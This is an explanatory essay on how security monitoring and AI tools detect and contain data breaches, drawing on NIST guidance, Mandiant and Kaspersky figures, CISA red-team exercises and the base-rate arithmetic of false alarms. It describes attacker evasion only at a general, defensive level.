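# Whether AI can detect and contain a data breach, and the limits of automated security monitoring

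## What it means to detect a breach and what it means to contain one

A data breach occurs when someone obtains data they have no right to, such as a stranger who breaks into a company's network or an employee who copies customer files for private use. Organisations try to catch both with software that records activity on their computers and raises an alarm when it looks wrong. Some of this software uses machine learning to spot unusual activity, and language models, the technology behind chatbots, have begun to do part of the work of investigating the alarms.

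Detecting a breach means judging correctly, from records, that an intrusion is under way or has already happened. Containing it means taking action, such as disconnecting a machine from the network or disabling an account. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines containment as "preventing the expansion of an incident". An AI system can correctly detect a breach and the organisation that runs it can still lose the data.

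### How an intruder reaches the data

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK, which sorts techniques by the goal they serve. The current version lists fifteen goals for attacks on business networks. Five of them are enough to describe a typical data theft from start to finish, using an invented hospital as an example.

The intruder needs initial access. A clerk at the hospital receives a convincing email and types a password into a fake login page. (Intruders can also exploit a newly discovered flaw in network equipment, or a supplier's software that an attacker tampered with before it reached the customer.) The intruder can now use the clerk's account, which gives access to the appointment calendar and little else.

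The next step is credential access, the theft of further account names and passwords. Suppose the intruder obtains the login of a technician who looks after the hospital's servers. The defenders' job becomes much harder, because the records now show the technician logging in. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980) calls such an intruder a masquerader. The computer treats anyone with the right name and password as the legitimate user, so only a change in habits, such as odd hours or an unusual volume of data, might give the masquerader away.

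The intruder can use the technician's account to move from machine to machine, which security staff call lateral movement. Intruders sometimes install their own remote-access tools for this. They can also use stolen credentials with the operating system's own tools, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes may be stealthier. At the hospital, the intruder ends up at the server that holds the patient records.

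The remaining stages are collection, in which the intruder gathers the records, and exfiltration, in which the intruder copies them out of the hospital's systems to a place the intruder controls. According to MITRE, attackers often compress and encrypt the data first, and may limit the size of each transfer to attract less notice. Once the copy is on an outside server, the hospital can't get it back by acting on its own network.

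Real intrusions are less orderly than this sequence. An intruder may steal credentials and move on to other systems several times. A dishonest employee, who already has a valid account and a plausible reason to be there, skips most of the sequence and begins at collection. Ransomware gangs copy the files and then lock the originals. An intruder may also try to evade or disable the defences at any stage. ATT&CK used to group all such behaviour under "Defense Evasion". Version 19, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to April 28, splits it into Stealth, which covers actions that pass for normal behaviour, and Defense Impairment, which covers damage to the security tools that stops defenders from seeing what is happening or trusting what they see.

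### From a record to a response

On the defenders' side there is also a sequence, and every link in it has to hold.

It begins with telemetry, the records of activity that computers, networks and cloud services send to a monitoring system. Each record describes an event, which in the NIST guidance means any observable occurrence on the organisation's systems: a login attempt, a software update, an application answering a request. Nearly all events are innocent. Two kinds of product handle most of this material:

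- A SIEM (security information and event management system) is the central store. Under the definition in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), it collects, centralises and analyses log data from across a network. Without one, an investigator has to log into each machine separately and gather the records by hand.
- EDR (endpoint detection and response) is software on the individual computers. It watches laptops, servers and phones continuously and, in the description that IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* gives, can also respond automatically to the threats it identifies. EDR therefore sits at both ends of the sequence, since it supplies telemetry and can also block a program or isolate the machine it runs on.

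A detector, which may be a fixed rule or a statistical model, then checks the telemetry. When something matches, it raises an alert, a message that some activity may be an attack. A simple rule might raise one after more than ten failed passwords in a short period, an example from Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (conference 1986, journal 1987).

The idea of having a machine do this reading is older still. In 1980 James P. Anderson Co. proposed a program that would read a computer's accounting records once a day and list sessions that fell far outside a user's normal range. Denning's model did the same job in real time. The paper closes with questions that are still relevant, including "Can we detect most intrusions before significant damage is done?" and whether the system should then act on its own.

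Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches them and responds to incidents. The team starts with triage, in which someone reviews each alert and either dismisses it or escalates it for investigation. Most alerts turn out not to be incidents. Under the NIST guidance, the team investigates escalated alerts to confirm that an incident has occurred, then estimates how severe it is and how urgently it needs a response.

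After triage, someone with the authority to do so must approve the response, a step that diagrams of the process tend to leave out. Disconnecting a hospital's records server may stop a thief, but it will also prevent the emergency department from checking patients' allergies. The Australian Signals Directorate advises executives that one reason to keep monitoring in-house is that an organisation's own staff will generally have the authority to question users and start a response.

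Typical containment measures are to quarantine malicious software, move an infected computer to an isolated network, block traffic or revoke credentials. Products called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) carry out some of these automatically by following a "playbook", a list of actions that staff set in advance. People still authorise these actions, but they do so when they approve the playbook, before they know what the incident will look like. Containment is narrower than eradication, which means removing the intruder's software, disabling the accounts they used and repairing the flaws that let them in.

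AI is now used at nearly every step after the first. Detectors compare a user's behaviour with a learned baseline, much as Denning proposed. Language models are used mostly for triage. Each agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) starts from a single alert and searches a live SIEM for evidence before deciding how to handle the alert, roughly as a junior analyst does. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* (2026) describes a group of AI agents in a large telecom operator's core 5G network, and argues that a mature SOC struggles less with triage than with keeping its detection rules up to date. A few products reach the end of the sequence. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports on an agent designed to contain attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when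 its confidence is high.

### Knowing about a breach and losing the data anyway

An AI system might correctly identify a breach, and the organisation might still be unable to prevent or limit it. The useful question is which step fails, because faster detection does not help if nobody is allowed to unplug a server. There are four main possibilities.

The hospital's detector notices an enormous outbound transfer forty minutes after it ended, when the data has already left. This delay comes partly from how systems keep records. Denning observed that a record written when an action starts permits an immediate alarm, whereas one written when the action finishes contains more information, such as how many patient files the user retrieved, but comes too late for an immediate alarm. Nelson and colleagues describe the same tension over a whole attack. A team that waits may see more obvious signs,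 but the damage may also be much larger by then.

**Someone dismisses the alert.** The detector raised a correct alert in time, but the analyst on duty had already closed dozens of similar false alerts that morning and closed this one too. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of "alert fatigue", in which teams swamped by false alarms miss real incidents or respond to them late. The analyst may also be a language model. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the breach of the phone-software company 3CX to argue that AI agents should need stronger evidence before they close an alert.

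A team can detect a breach and still fail to contain it because nobody available has the authority to act or because the action is incomplete. A night shift may believe an alert but be unable to reach the one manager who is allowed to take a records server offline. Or a team may promptly isolate a clerk's computer while the intruder carries on with a technician's account. Nelson and colleagues call working out the size of an incident one of the hardest parts of the response, and warn that a superficial assessment can let it continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching. Some teams delay containment on purpose, steering the intruder into a decoy system to gather evidence. The NIST guidance advises talking to lawyers first, since the intruder may use the extra time to compromise something else.

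**The intruder has compromised the monitor.** Anderson's report described a "clandestine" user who controls the machine so completely that it keeps no trace of that user's actions. This case fits the claim only in part. If the intruder blocks an alert on its way to the SOC, or disables the tool that should isolate a machine, the system has detected the breach but cannot act on it. If the intruder falsifies the telemetry itself, the system may not detect the breach at all. The NIST guidance therefore advises organisations to monitor their security tools for signs of tampering as well.

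One of these failures can lead to another. When an analyst dismisses an alert, the next alert about the same intrusion often comes days later, when it is too late. An intrusion that no detector ever flags is a different kind of failure, and it is usually what people mean by "AI missed the breach."

### Preventing, limiting and finding out afterwards

"We caught it" can describe three different results. Suppose the hospital holds 400,000 patient records. If the SOC locks the technician's account before the intruder opens any of them, it has prevented the theft of patient data, even though an intrusion took place. (The NIST definition of an incident includes this case, because it covers events that "imminently" jeopardise information as well as those that already have.) If the SOC locks the account after 30,000 records have gone, it has limited the breach and protected the other 370,000. If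 the hospital hears of the theft from the police a month later, it has learned of the breach but has neither prevented nor limited it.

A detection rate, the share of attack events that a detector flags, does not measure containment. A system could flag every theft in a test and still prevent none if each alert arrived after the copying was over.

Learning of a breach late is still very useful. The hospital can tell its patients, who can then watch for fraud, and the law or its contracts may oblige it to do so. It can replace the clerk's and the technician's passwords, which the intruder could otherwise use to get back in. It can find and close the original way in, and send a description of the attack to other hospitals that the same group may try next. It can also check whether the intruder is still in its systems. But it cannot undo the disclosure, and patients' diagnoses and dates of birth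 can't be replaced the way passwords can.

### The argument over automation

If delay is what turns a detected intrusion into a completed theft, the obvious remedy is to remove people from the response. Aubley (2026) argues for this in *Autonomous AI Defense: It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash*, claiming that autonomous systems can find and fix threats at machine speed. The Australian Signals Directorate makes the more modest claim that a SOAR platform can match the speed of automated attackers to the extent that it automates the response. The agency says such a platform also frees staff for harder problems but insists that it will never replace them.

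The same agency also warns that a badly tuned system produces more alarms than anyone can read, and that a badly configured automatic response mistakes ordinary work for an attack and cuts it off. In a hospital, that interruption could be worse than the data theft. The agency therefore considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced security team. Intruders would also like to control software that can disconnect machines and revoke accounts, and responding faster does not address that risk.

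The two sides are partly discussing different steps. Aubley's argument is strongest for containment, where minutes may determine how much data leaves, and Vuksan's is strongest for triage, where a quick wrong answer ends the investigation. The arguments conflict when a single agent does both jobs, because in judging the alert it also decides whether to act. The NIST guidance suggests automating some containment actions, and recommends that incident handlers be able to choose their own measures instead of, or in addition to, the automatic ones.

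## What monitoring systems record and what they never see

A detector can analyse only telemetry, so even an excellent model cannot detect an intruder's action if it leaves no record, or a record that looks exactly like ordinary work. Most organisations gather telemetry from their computers, the network that connects them, login systems, and the cloud services that now hold much of their data.

### What the four main sources record

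EDR software supplies the most detailed records. On each laptop or server where it runs, it records which programs start, what files they open, what code they load and which addresses they contact. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that when CISA's testers attacked a water utility in a recent exercise, an alert about a program loading an unexpected code library exposed them. But EDR records can't expose a masquerader who opens the patient database with the technician's usual tool.

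Intruders have good reason to work this way, because security software easily recognises well-known malicious programs. BEACON, a remote-control program that intruders favoured for years, turned up in 28% of the cases that Mandiant, a Google-owned firm, investigated in 2021 but only 2% of those from 2025, according to its annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Some intruders have presumably switched to other malware, but the report also describes many who rely on legitimate tools and functions already in place.

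Network sensors record which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data passed. They can cover devices that don't run EDR, but they can't read encrypted traffic. A sensor at the hospital's boundary can record that a server sent 40 gigabytes to a commercial storage provider, but not whether the files were X-ray images being backed up or patient records being stolen. If the hospital keeps its own backups with the same provider, the destination won't look suspicious either. An organisation can decrypt and inspect traffic at a gateway, though this costs money and reduces privacy, and it won't reveal the contents of files that a thief encrypted before sending. Boundary sensors also miss data copied directly from one cloud service to another.

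Sign-in logs list the account, the time, the approximate location and whether the user passed a second check, such as a code on a phone (multi-factor authentication, or MFA). They can help catch an intruder who logs in to someone else's account from an unlikely country. But intruders also steal session tokens, small pieces of data that a service issues after login to keep the user logged in. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), these tokens often stay valid after the user logs out, so a thief can take over a session without setting off an MFA alert.

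Sign-in logs help least when the account is genuine. In 2025 Mandiant investigated cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs under false or stolen identities. Their employers had issued the accounts they used, and the median case went undetected for 122 days.

Cloud services log requests to their programming interfaces, which software uses to read and change data. A typical entry records the account or application that made the request, the operation and the time. The level of detail depends on the customer's settings, and logging of individual reads often has to be turned on separately.

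A bigger difficulty is that many of these requests come from applications, not people. In the first half of 2025, a group that Mandiant tracks as UNC6040 phoned employees and persuaded them to authorise the group's own version of a legitimate business application. From then on, the application's requests for data came with the customer's approval. The victims later received demands for money to keep the stolen data private.

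Theft can still be detected. The technician's login, a query that returns 400,000 patient records and a long upload may each look normal, but the three together are odd. The best reason to keep logs in a central store and have models search it is to find such combinations. This works only if the logs of all three events reach the store.

### Devices and systems that nobody monitors

Routers, firewalls and VPN appliances (which staff use to connect from home) usually can't run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. Mandiant's announcement of its *M-Trends 2026* report (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that deliberately target such devices. The devices have little storage, so investigators find few traces, and some of the malware runs only in memory. Because network traffic passes through these devices, an intruder who controls one can use its built-in capture function to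 collect passwords and sensitive data without accessing a computer that runs EDR.

Hypervisors, the software that lets one physical machine run many virtual servers, have a similar problem. EDR inside a virtual server records only what happens in that server, so an intruder who controls the hypervisor can copy the server's whole disk from outside without the EDR recording anything. Mandiant has seen intruders extract databases of user accounts this way and advises organisations to send the hypervisor's own logs to the SIEM.

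Some evidence of a breach is stored on other organizations' machines. When intruders steal access keys from a software supplier and use them to enter its customers' accounts, any record of the theft is in the supplier's logs. The customer's logs begin later and show a valid key being used by what appears to be a trusted supplier. Of the intrusions whose entry route Mandiant could identify, it traced 5% to a compromised third party.

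Organisations also lose track of devices when staff install a network appliance and leave the company without anyone adding it to the list of things to patch and monitor. Backups are neglected too. The security company Kaspersky sells "compromise assessments", which are searches for intrusions that a client's existing tools have missed. Davison (2026), in *Missed incidents and threat response gaps compromise businesses*, reports that 40% of the web shells (malicious scripts on web servers) Kaspersky found had gone undetected in backups. A client that cleaned its servers and then restored them from those backups could have reinstalled the intruder's script.

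A model cannot directly flag activity that nobody recorded, but a capable one can sometimes infer a hidden intrusion from its effects elsewhere. For example, an intruder who moves from an unmonitored router to a monitored server leaves traces on the server. An unexpected stop in a device's logs can also be a clue, and Mandiant recommends an automatic alert when this happens. But these methods require either another working sensor or a device that used to send logs. If an intruder works entirely from a router that has never sent logs, turning on its logging will help more than buying a better detector.

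### Logs that expire before anyone reads them

Storing logs costs money, so organisations delete them after a set period, commonly 90 days. Mandiant compares that period with its cases in which intruders planted the BRICKSTORM backdoor on appliances without EDR and went undetected for an average of 393 days.

Suppose the hospital's intruder arrives on day 1 and the hospital finds out on day 393. With 90-day retention, the oldest surviving record dates from day 304. Records from the first 303 days, or 77% of the intrusion, are gone. The system deleted the record of the entry itself about ten months before the hospital discovered the intrusion.

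The hospital therefore can't identify the flaw that let the intruder in or be sure that the flaw is fixed. It also can't establish how many patient records the intruder took. If 30,000 were taken in the second month, the evidence expired in the fifth. A victim in this position may have to assume that every record was taken, which here would mean writing to all 400,000 patients.

Mandiant advises keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. That would be a large improvement, but in the average BRICKSTORM case it would still lose the first 28 days, which are the ones that contain the entry. (The 393 days are an average, so a few very long intrusions may have pulled the number up.)

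Short log retention does less harm to a detector that reads each record as it arrives than to a defender who must search past records. If researchers publish the signs of a new backdoor ten months after an intrusion began, the defender can search for them only as far back as the retained logs go. A model that learns normal behaviour from the past 90 days has a related problem, because its training data may include the intruder's activity.

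Intruders also delete logs, and some disable the sensors. Mandiant has observed them clearing system logs and disguising when files changed. The usual defence is to copy every record immediately to a central store, so that the evidence survives if the compromised machine is wiped. CISA (2025) gave similar advice after an intrusion at a US federal agency, recommending centralised logs sent "out-of-band", on a separate channel from the network they describe. The agency's telemetry had worked at least in part, since CISA began its investigation after the agency's own security operations centre observed several endpoint alerts.

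### How long intruders stay, and who notices them

Most discussions of dwell time rely on Mandiant's figures. The 2026 edition of its report draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations, and its statistics cover targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025. Mandiant found a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean workers.

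Victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party, such as the police or a security company, told them in 34% of cases, and the intruders told them in the remaining 14%, typically with a ransom note. The median time to detection was nine days when victims noticed the intrusion themselves and 25 days when they heard from outsiders. Nine days is short compared with the overall median of 416 days in 2011, but it is ample time to copy a database. Criminals work much faster than that, with one group typically handing its access to the next within 22 seconds.

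The median time before victims learned of an intrusion rose from 11 days to 14, but this doesn't show that detection got worse. The median fell from ten days to nine for victims who noticed by themselves and rose from 11 to 25 for those notified by outsiders. Mandiant thinks the overall change largely reflects the number of espionage and North Korean worker cases. The share of victims who noticed by themselves rose from 43% to 52%, but it had been 62% in 2017, 59% in 2020 and 37% in 2022, so one year's improvement isn't much of a trend.

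All of these numbers describe one firm's clients. The sample excludes intrusions that nobody has noticed, and probably also those that a SOC shut down within minutes, because the SOC had little reason to call in outside investigators. The sample is useful for learning what serious, discovered intrusions look like, but much less useful for estimating what share of all intrusions organisations catch.

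Missing logs also distort investigators' findings. If the earliest records have expired, investigators may date the intrusion from a later event and underestimate the dwell time. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 cases and labels the other 60% "No Observed Data Theft", but data may still have been stolen in some of those cases.

Kaspersky selects cases differently for its assessments, which give a gloomier picture. Davison reports that 31% of the incidents had been going on for more than three months, and that 52% of the high-severity compromises were discovered only after 90 days, when a standard log store would have begun to lose the evidence. Clients had missed 60% of the incidents because their tools raised no high-confidence alert. A service that searches for overlooked intrusions will naturally find old ones, and Kaspersky also sells services to address the problem.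 Still, Mandiant's sample probably lacks cases like these.

Neither set of figures isolates the effect of AI. Mandiant's headline numbers don't separate clients that use AI-based detectors from clients that don't, and its definition of internal detection includes employees' reports of something odd as well as alerts from security products. Better models might have contributed to the rise to 52%, but this evidence can't show whether they did. Kutscher comments on attackers' use of AI, saying that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI and still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

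### One red team, two organisations

In two simultaneous red-team assessments, CISA staff attacked two organisations that had asked to be tested. This came close to showing how different organisations cope with the same intruder, which case files can't do. CISA published the results on 25 August 2026 in an advisory called "A Tale of Two SOCs". Organisation A provides government services, and Organisation B is the water utility.

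At organisation A, the testers found a web application that still had its default passwords. They used it to send phishing emails from an internal address and gained access to four workstations. From there they took control of the organisation's whole Windows network, reached its sensitive business systems and moved into its cloud accounts. Paganini (2026) recounts in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that the testers then read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed, and nobody had.

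During a red-team exercise at organization B, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The security operations center (SOC) isolated their workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to the advisory cited in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026). This would have ended the exercise, so insiders who knew about the test gave the red team the access it would have had if the SOC had missed the intrusion.

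| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about the red team | Low and medium severity, among thousands of false positives | Medium severity, when the first malicious files ran |
| Security staff | Several SOCs with different EDR products and no shared view | Analysts who investigated alerts and coordinated with engineers |
| Power to act | Limited authority and no written escalation procedure | Authority to act quickly |
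| Response to the first intrusion | None | Isolated all three workstations within 20 minutes |
| Access rules for cloud applications | Not in place | Not in place |
| Procedure for revoking stolen tokens | None | None |

A's failure came after its tools had recorded the intruders and raised alerts. B's decisive alert was rated only medium, no higher than some of the alerts A's staff ignored. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), an analysis from the water sector's security body, credits B's staff with knowing what normal activity looked like and having permission to act, and discounts the idea that they had a bigger budget. CISA also attributes the difference to people and processes, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

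Two volunteers are a small sample, and the attacks weren't identical. A's employees received phishing emails from a colleague's domain, which are easier to trust than a stranger's. But the result agrees with an earlier exercise at a federal agency. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that nobody there noticed the testers for five months. That agency had both problems. It did not properly analyse its EDR alerts each day, and CISA (2024) found that it did not collect, retain or analyse logs effectively. Its defenders also concentrated on known signs of attack, which made unfamiliar methods harder to detect.

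Despite B's good result, once the red team had its replacement access, it found a password stored in plain text and used it to take over B's Windows network as well. It also reached every employee's email. The SOC did quarantine a machine that led towards the water plant's control systems. Its cloud detectors flagged a scanning tool and an unusual volume of requests, but only after the red team was already in the cloud accounts.

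Both organisations had rules for how people could sign in but none for applications, so an application with broad permissions could read mail without meeting the conditions a person would. This cloud weakness is apparently widespread. IntelFusions notes that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation apply such rules to applications. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) lists cloud blind spots, isolated teams and too many separate tools among the main lessons.

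A's analysts did examine one of the real alerts, which concerned the red team's activity on a server that manages software across the organisation's computers. They couldn't find out who owned the server or what it was for, so they closed the alert as a false positive. A language model would have faced the same difficulty unless someone had recorded the server's owner and purpose somewhere it could search.

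## How detectors decide, and why most alarms are false

The analysts at organisation A who closed a genuine alert as a false positive had reason to expect one, since thousands of other alerts in their queue were false. Most security teams are in a similar position. This is partly because detectors mistake ordinary work for attacks, and each type of detector does so in its own way. Attacks are also so rare on most networks that even a detector that seldom makes mistakes will produce mostly false alarms.

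### Signatures, anomalies and trained classifiers

A signature is a written description of something attackers do. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reproduces one from SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. It covers certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also encode any file as plain text, which thieves sometimes do before sending data out. Each time a program starts, the detector checks whether it is certutil and whether the command includes the "encode" option, and raises a medium-severity alert if both are true. An administrator who encodes a certificate to paste into an email sets off the same alert as a thief, and the rule's notes include a warning that legitimate use will cause some false positives.

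A signature can catch a new attack only if the attack repeats something old, which happens fairly often. Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, examined the network rules at a commercial SOC. One rule, last updated in 2014, looks for the odd internet addresses that the Zeus malware generated, and it caught a different infection that generated similar ones. Of the 42 incidents in the data, ten were caught only by rules that hadn't been updated for more than two years, and another four only by rules no more than a week old.

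Broad signatures catch more variants of an attack, but they also match more harmless activity. One rule in the study flags any outgoing web request with the default label set by the Go programming language's web software, because some malware never changes that label. Some legitimate programs don't change it either, and one such program can trigger an alert with every request it sends.

Anomaly detection instead compares new activity with normal behaviour. Suppose that over the past 90 days the hospital technician's account opened an average of 40 patient files a day, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10. The detector scores each new day by how many standard deviations it lies above the average, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 4, that means more than 80 files. If an intruder uses the account to open 400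 files, the score is 36. This method can catch new kinds of attack because it doesn't need a description of them beforehand. But it will also raise a false alarm if the technician opens hundreds of files to move the hospital's records to a new server.

An intruder who opens 75 files a day stays under the threshold. Copying all 400,000 records at that rate would take more than 14 years, so the detector limits the theft without raising an alert. The intruder might also increase the number slowly, until the detector treats the theft as normal. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists this as a known weakness of anomaly detection.

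A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. For the hospital, the training data might be 50,000 commands from its servers, 500 of them from past intrusions. Training adjusts the model until it gives those 500 high scores and the rest low ones. The model might learn, for example, that malicious commands tend to download a file and run it in one step. The detector then scores each new command and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. It can catch a new attack that resembles the old ones, but will probably miss one that doesn't. It may also flag an administrator's script that downloads and runs an update.

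Labelling the examples is hard because a failed break-in attempt looks like an attack but needs no response. Yang, Chen and colleagues argue in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that such attempts don't belong in the "benign" class, but that a model trained to classify them as malicious may produce even more irrelevant alerts.

### What rare attacks do to precision

Analysts work from alerts, so they care about precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks. Precision depends on the detection rate D, the false positive rate F and the base rate b, which is the share of all events that belong to attacks. Out of N events, b·N belong to attacks, and the detector flags D·b·N of those. The other (1 − b)·N are harmless, and the detector flags F·(1 − b)·N of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms, N cancels:

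precision = D·b / (D·b + F·(1 − b))

Axelsson applied Bayes' theorem to alarms at an imaginary site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 records a day. The site suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves ten records, so the share of records that belong to attacks, b, is 20 in a million, or 0.00002.

Suppose a detector catches all 20 malicious records (D = 1) and wrongly flags one harmless record in a thousand (F = 0.001). Each day it raises 20 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are real. If F falls to 0.00001, there are ten false alarms a day, and 67% of alarms are real. If D then drops to a more realistic 0.7, that share falls only to 58%.

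F matters much more than D, which is easier to see with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a record belongs to an attack are about 1 to 50,000. An alarm multiplies those odds by D/F. With D = 1 and F = 0.001, the multiplier is 1,000, which gives odds of 1 to 50. D can't exceed 1, so once a detector catches most attacks, the only way to make the multiplier much larger is to reduce F.

Statistically, the absence of an alarm is far more reliable than an alarm. With D = 0.7, only about six in a million unflagged records belong to an attack, but those six may be the records of the theft.

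A precision figure means little without the base rate, b, because precision depends on b. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) re-examines MAGIC, a research detector that reads records of how programs and files interact. On a standard dataset, the same MAGIC alarms had a precision of 0.944 with one set of labels for the attack and below 0.001 with another. Much of the gap came from the two sets' different base rates.

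Newer models have the same problem. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) describes a neural network that caught about 98.8% of attacks in tests and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless traffic. On a network with 50,000 connections an hour, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in that time, compared with 2,750 for an older type of model. The paper claims this reduction would allow an otherwise overwhelmed team to function, which is hard to accept because the team would still have to dismiss a false alarm every 3.6 seconds. If five of the 50,000 connections were attacks, only about 0.5% of the alerts would be real.

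Axelsson had to guess how common attacks were, but Yang and colleagues had 115 million real alerts from four years of network monitoring at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were related to a successful attack. On the day someone misused an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, the monitoring tool raised one relevant alert among 24,921.

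Calling the rest "false" is imprecise. At least 27% of the alerts from 2020 to 2022 were for real attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the detector correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation. A contractor's security test, for example, deliberately imitates an attack. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up without documenting it. Training on network traffic could not have revealed the scanner's origin, but recording it in a shared list would have.

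This was one research network, unusually open to outside users, and the data left out alerts from individual computers. But Teuwen and Zambon found a similar imbalance at two customers of a commercial SOC, where the rules produced about 30 million alerts in 390 days and the SOC reported 42 incidents. The analysts saw fewer than 30 million alerts, because that total includes alerts from rules the SOC had switched off for being too noisy. A small minority of rules produced most of the alerts, while about 80% of the rules that fired raised less than one alert a day.

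### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold makes the detector flag only the most suspicious events, which reduces both F and D. The table shows how one detector would perform on Axelsson's million records at three possible settings. The middle row is the performance Axelsson thought a useful detector would need, and the other two rows are invented.

| Threshold | D | F | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Attack records missed |
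|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.001 | 19 | 1,000 | 2% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.00001 | 14 | 10 | 58% | 6 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 16 |

A graph of D against F for every possible threshold is called a ROC curve. Every ROC curve has the same two ends, because a detector that flags nothing has D = 0 and F = 0, and one that flags everything has D = 1 and F = 1. A better detector's curve rises more steeply between them. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the detector's curve but does not change the curve. Axelsson compared the medium setting with published tests of the time and found that the anomaly detectors' false positive rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors came close, but in one large evaluation, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

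Experts disagree about whether to accept more false alarms or risk missing more attacks. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a classifier for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate. They would still rather have analysts sift through false alarms than risk missing an attack. That is reasonable at ten false alarms a day, but at 1,000 it works only if analysts really look at them all, and Axelsson doubted that people would keep taking such a detector seriously.

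A detector can miss most of an intrusion's records and still catch the intrusion. At the high setting, the chance of missing all ten records is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, if each record's chance of being caught is independent. In practice, an intruder who looks like the technician in one record probably looks like the technician in the next nine, so the chance of missing all ten is probably higher.

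Signatures have no threshold to adjust, but staff make the same tradeoff when they add an exclusion, a condition under which a rule raises no alert. One SigmaHQ rule raises an alert when someone deletes important scheduled tasks. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus software kept setting it off, so a maintainer excluded all accounts that belong to machines rather than people. The change was sensible, but it also meant the rule would miss an intruder who deleted those tasks using a machine account.

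Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted such changes over nine years. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that provided the only coverage of an attack technique. An ordinary program with no special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that depend on a file's location or name. These figures describe a public collection, and a SOC that uses it may add or remove exclusions itself.

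### Why no detector can be perfect

A detector that separated attacks from harmless activity without error would need no compromise over thresholds. Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no such detector can exist for one version of the problem, identifying viruses, which the proof defines as programs that infect other programs. Suppose a checker can examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus. Cohen describes a program that runs the checker on its own code, then infects nothing if the answer is "virus" and infects other programs if the answer is "not a virus". The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

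Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* derives the same result from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will stop. Evans takes any program, prevents it from infecting anything, and attaches an infection routine to the end. The combined program is a virus only if the original program stops, so a perfect virus checker could also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

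Neither argument depends on how the checker works, so a more intelligent one can't get around them. But they rule out only a checker that is right about every possible program. A checker could still have D = 0.7 and F = 0.00001, or do much better on the programs people actually run. It could also err in only one direction. For example, the hospital could block every program not on an approved list, which would stop any virus not on the list but also some useful software. Evans adds that real computers have finite memory, so a perfect check is possible for them in theory, though it would take an astronomically long time.

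Despite this result, any particular virus can be detected, although a virus writer can also find a way around any particular detector. Cohen suggested accepting some errors of both kinds and reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold. A virus whose author knew the threshold could stay below it, but it would have to spread more slowly, like the intruder who opens 75 files a day.

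The proof concerns predicting what a program will do. A detector looking for data theft mostly reads records of what has already happened, and the harder question is whether the person was allowed to do it. Cohen's paper has an example of this. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself, although this is normal.

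### Ways to improve the odds

Defenders have little control over how often someone attacks them. But they can require more evidence before raising an alarm, which lowers F, or change what they count as an event, which changes b.

Suppose each of the five stages of the hospital theft, from initial access to exfiltration, has a weak detector that catches half of all intruders and wrongly flags 1% of harmless accounts on a given day. The SOC raises an alarm only when at least three of the five detectors flag the same account. If the detectors' errors are independent, this combination still catches half of all intruders, but the false-alarm rate F falls from 1% to about 0.001%.

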